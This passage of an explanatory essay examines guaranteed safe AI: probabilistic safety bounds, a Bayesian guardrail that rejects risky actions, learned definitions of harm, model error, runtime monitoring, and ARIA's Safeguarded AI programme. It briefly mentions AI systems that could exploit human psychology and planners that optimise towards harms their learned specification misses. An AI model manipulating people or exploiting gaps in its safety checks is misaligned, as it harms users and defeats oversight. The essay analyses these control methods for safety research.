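$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}^{M}(\tau\notin G)\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

In an online discussion, Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that the proposal's specification may itself involve probabilities of harmful outcomes, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. He is objecting to some critics' reading of the proposal as a promise that nothing will ever go wrong.

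This problem has the same structure as the one that certificates solve for a pendulum or a tilt-rotor aircraft, but its scale makes it harder. Proofs for neural network controllers currently take hours even for systems with only a few dimensions and exact equations of motion, and nobody has such equations for a company or a city.

### Bounding harm when several theories fit the data

An AI system could also consider many world models at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) starts with a collection of theories about the world, each with a prior probability P(i). Updating on the data Z observed so far gives posterior probabilities P(i | Z). For each proposed action x, theory i predicts a probability of harm $h_i(x)$. A guardrail computes an upper limit on the true probability of harm and rejects the action if this limit exceeds a threshold.

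The limit depends on how far the data can mislead the system about the true theory i*. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{1}{P(i^*\mid Z)}=\sum_i \frac{P(i)}{P(i^*)}\cdot\frac{p_i(Z)}{p_{i^*}(Z)},$$

where $p_i(Z)$ is the probability that theory i gives to the data. If i* is true, none of the ratios $p_i/p_{i^*}$ rises on average as data arrive, so the whole sum doesn't either. It starts at 1/P(i*). By the argument used for certificates, the probability that it ever exceeds 1/(δP(i*)) is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δP(i*).

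It follows that, with the same probability and at all times,

$$h_{i^*}(x)\ \le\ \max_i\ \frac{P(i\mid Z)\,h_i(x)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}.$$

The maximum includes the true theory, whose harm prediction is multiplied by at least 1. Bengio and colleagues also prove that the true theory stays among the plausible ones if the plausibility cut-off is below δP(i*). The guardrail can therefore discard the implausible theories and use the highest harm prediction among the rest.

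Suppose the true theory had a prior probability of 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The cut-off must then be below 0.005. After some observations, theory A has probability 0.97 and predicts a 0.0001 risk of harm from an action, while theory B has probability 0.03 and predicts a risk of 0.2. The average risk is about 0.006, so a guardrail that uses the average and a threshold of 0.01 would accept the action. The cautious guardrail rejects it because theory B is above the cut-off and so counts as plausible. If later evidence reduces B's probability to 0.0001, the worst plausible prediction drops to 0.0001 and the cautious guardrail accepts the action. The formula with the maximum is less precise and still gives 0.02.

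The prior probability of the true theory is unknown, so the designer has to assume a minimum for it. With a million equally likely theories, the cut-off would have to be below 5 in 100 million, and a theory that predicts disaster would remain plausible for a long time. If no theory on the list is true, the proof doesn't apply.

Risk can also accumulate here, because the bound covers the harm from one action at a time. If the guardrail accepts 100 actions that each have a 1% risk, the probability of harm can reach 63%. A designer can prevent this by adding up the computed bounds and rejecting any action that would take the sum above a budget B. By the union bound, the total probability of harm is then at most B + δ.

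### Defining harm

For Pac-Man, the unsafe states are those where a ghost has caught it. Critics doubt that anyone can define harm as clearly for a general AI system. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online defence of the approach, names an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critiques.

In the comments on that defence, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. Another comment is about AI systems that could exploit human psychology. Defenders want to use the approach for such systems because people may not be able to interact with them safely. The critic asks how anyone would write a specification that rules out this exploitation, or a model of human psychology that a proof could rely on.

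One possible answer is to learn the unsafe set from examples. In 2025, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy tested a robot-arm filter that had learned what counts as a spill this way. It would be very hard to write an equation for every way rice can leave a bottle, but a person can tell at a glance whether any has spilled. So a machine can sometimes plan to avoid a failure even without a written definition of it.

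A learned set has errors of its own, however. If F is the set of runs that the learned definition marks as unsafe, then

$$\Pr(\text{harm})\ \le\ \Pr(F)+\Pr(\text{harm outside } F).$$

A planner or verifier can limit only the first term, and the second can be large. With only camera input, the robot arm's model assigned a low risk to many of the movements that caused a spill.

Optimisation can make this worse, because a planner that searches for policies with a low probability of F will favour those whose harmful effects the learned definition does not cover. The estimates for the simulated quadcopter had a similar bias.

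Spills are also an easy case, because people can produce as many as they need and agree on what one looks like. People can't produce as many examples of subtle manipulation as they need, and they don't agree on what it looks like. Nobody can collect examples of a catastrophe that has never happened. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some specifications don't have to be written by hand, but weak evidence that examples could define harm for general AI.

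Another answer is to start where precise specifications already exist. One participant in the discussion agrees that most of the proposal is far from ready but defends the part about software security, where AI could help in practical ways.

### Wrong models and late harm

A proof about a world model can fail to hold in the real world, and a small error at each step can add up to N times its size over N steps. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI want to use models that, like interval models, include more possible behaviours than the world has. The proof still holds if the real behaviour is among them. The critic who called the specifications risible also calls it risible to claim that such models can be both correct and precise enough to be useful. The quadcopter in the labyrinth is a small example of the concern, since its cautious model gave a lower bound that held but was almost useless.

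The plan also includes monitoring the system for anomalies while it runs. This is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right, and a monitor can reveal that it is wrong. The same critic likes the idea of monitoring but goes too far in calling it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. Still, the warning has to come early enough to act on, and some errors, like the full bottle that looks empty, may not show up until the harm is done.

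Harm may also come after the last step of the horizon. The heating controller did not account for what happened after its ten hours, and the encircled Pac-Man shows that moves that look safe for ten steps can still end badly. An AI system that writes software could leave a flaw that nobody exploits for years.

A longer horizon covers more of these cases, but the model's errors accumulate over more steps. Jansen and colleagues chose ten steps partly for this reason. Requiring a good final state worked for the heated rooms because two temperatures and a heater setting describe everything that matters later. For an AI system in the open world, someone would have to specify which final states lead to no delayed harm, and nobody knows how to write that specification either.

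### ARIA's programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on this approach through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which had a budget of £59 million and was originally led by David Dalrymple. The programme was meant to fill a gap in research on quantitative safety guarantees for AI.

ARIA has since decided to stop the second phase of the programme's Technical Area 2, which would have paid a dedicated team to develop the necessary machine learning capabilities. According to an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025), the programme's leaders had come to expect that many of these capabilities would soon arrive without such a team. They also thought it more likely than not that they would select none of the applicants.

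ARIA instead put more effort into Technical Area 1, which develops tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. Nora Ammann, formerly the programme's technical specialist, is now its director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, she describes how the plan has changed since early 2024. The programme is now moving towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

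ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in actual use. The projects' goals range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

This choice of applications avoids some of the hardest objections. Proving that a program never reads memory outside its permitted area requires a precise model of the program and the processor, but not of human psychology. Such a proof also doesn't require a probability of harm, because it usually establishes that something can't happen. Success would therefore show that AI can help with verification, but not whether anyone can build a world model and a specification for a general AI system.

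The programme is also accepting new proposals. ARIA opened the current round on 4 September 2026, with a cut-off on 31 October, and plans to notify applicants on 30 November. It expects to fund only a few projects this way and may make no awards in a given round.
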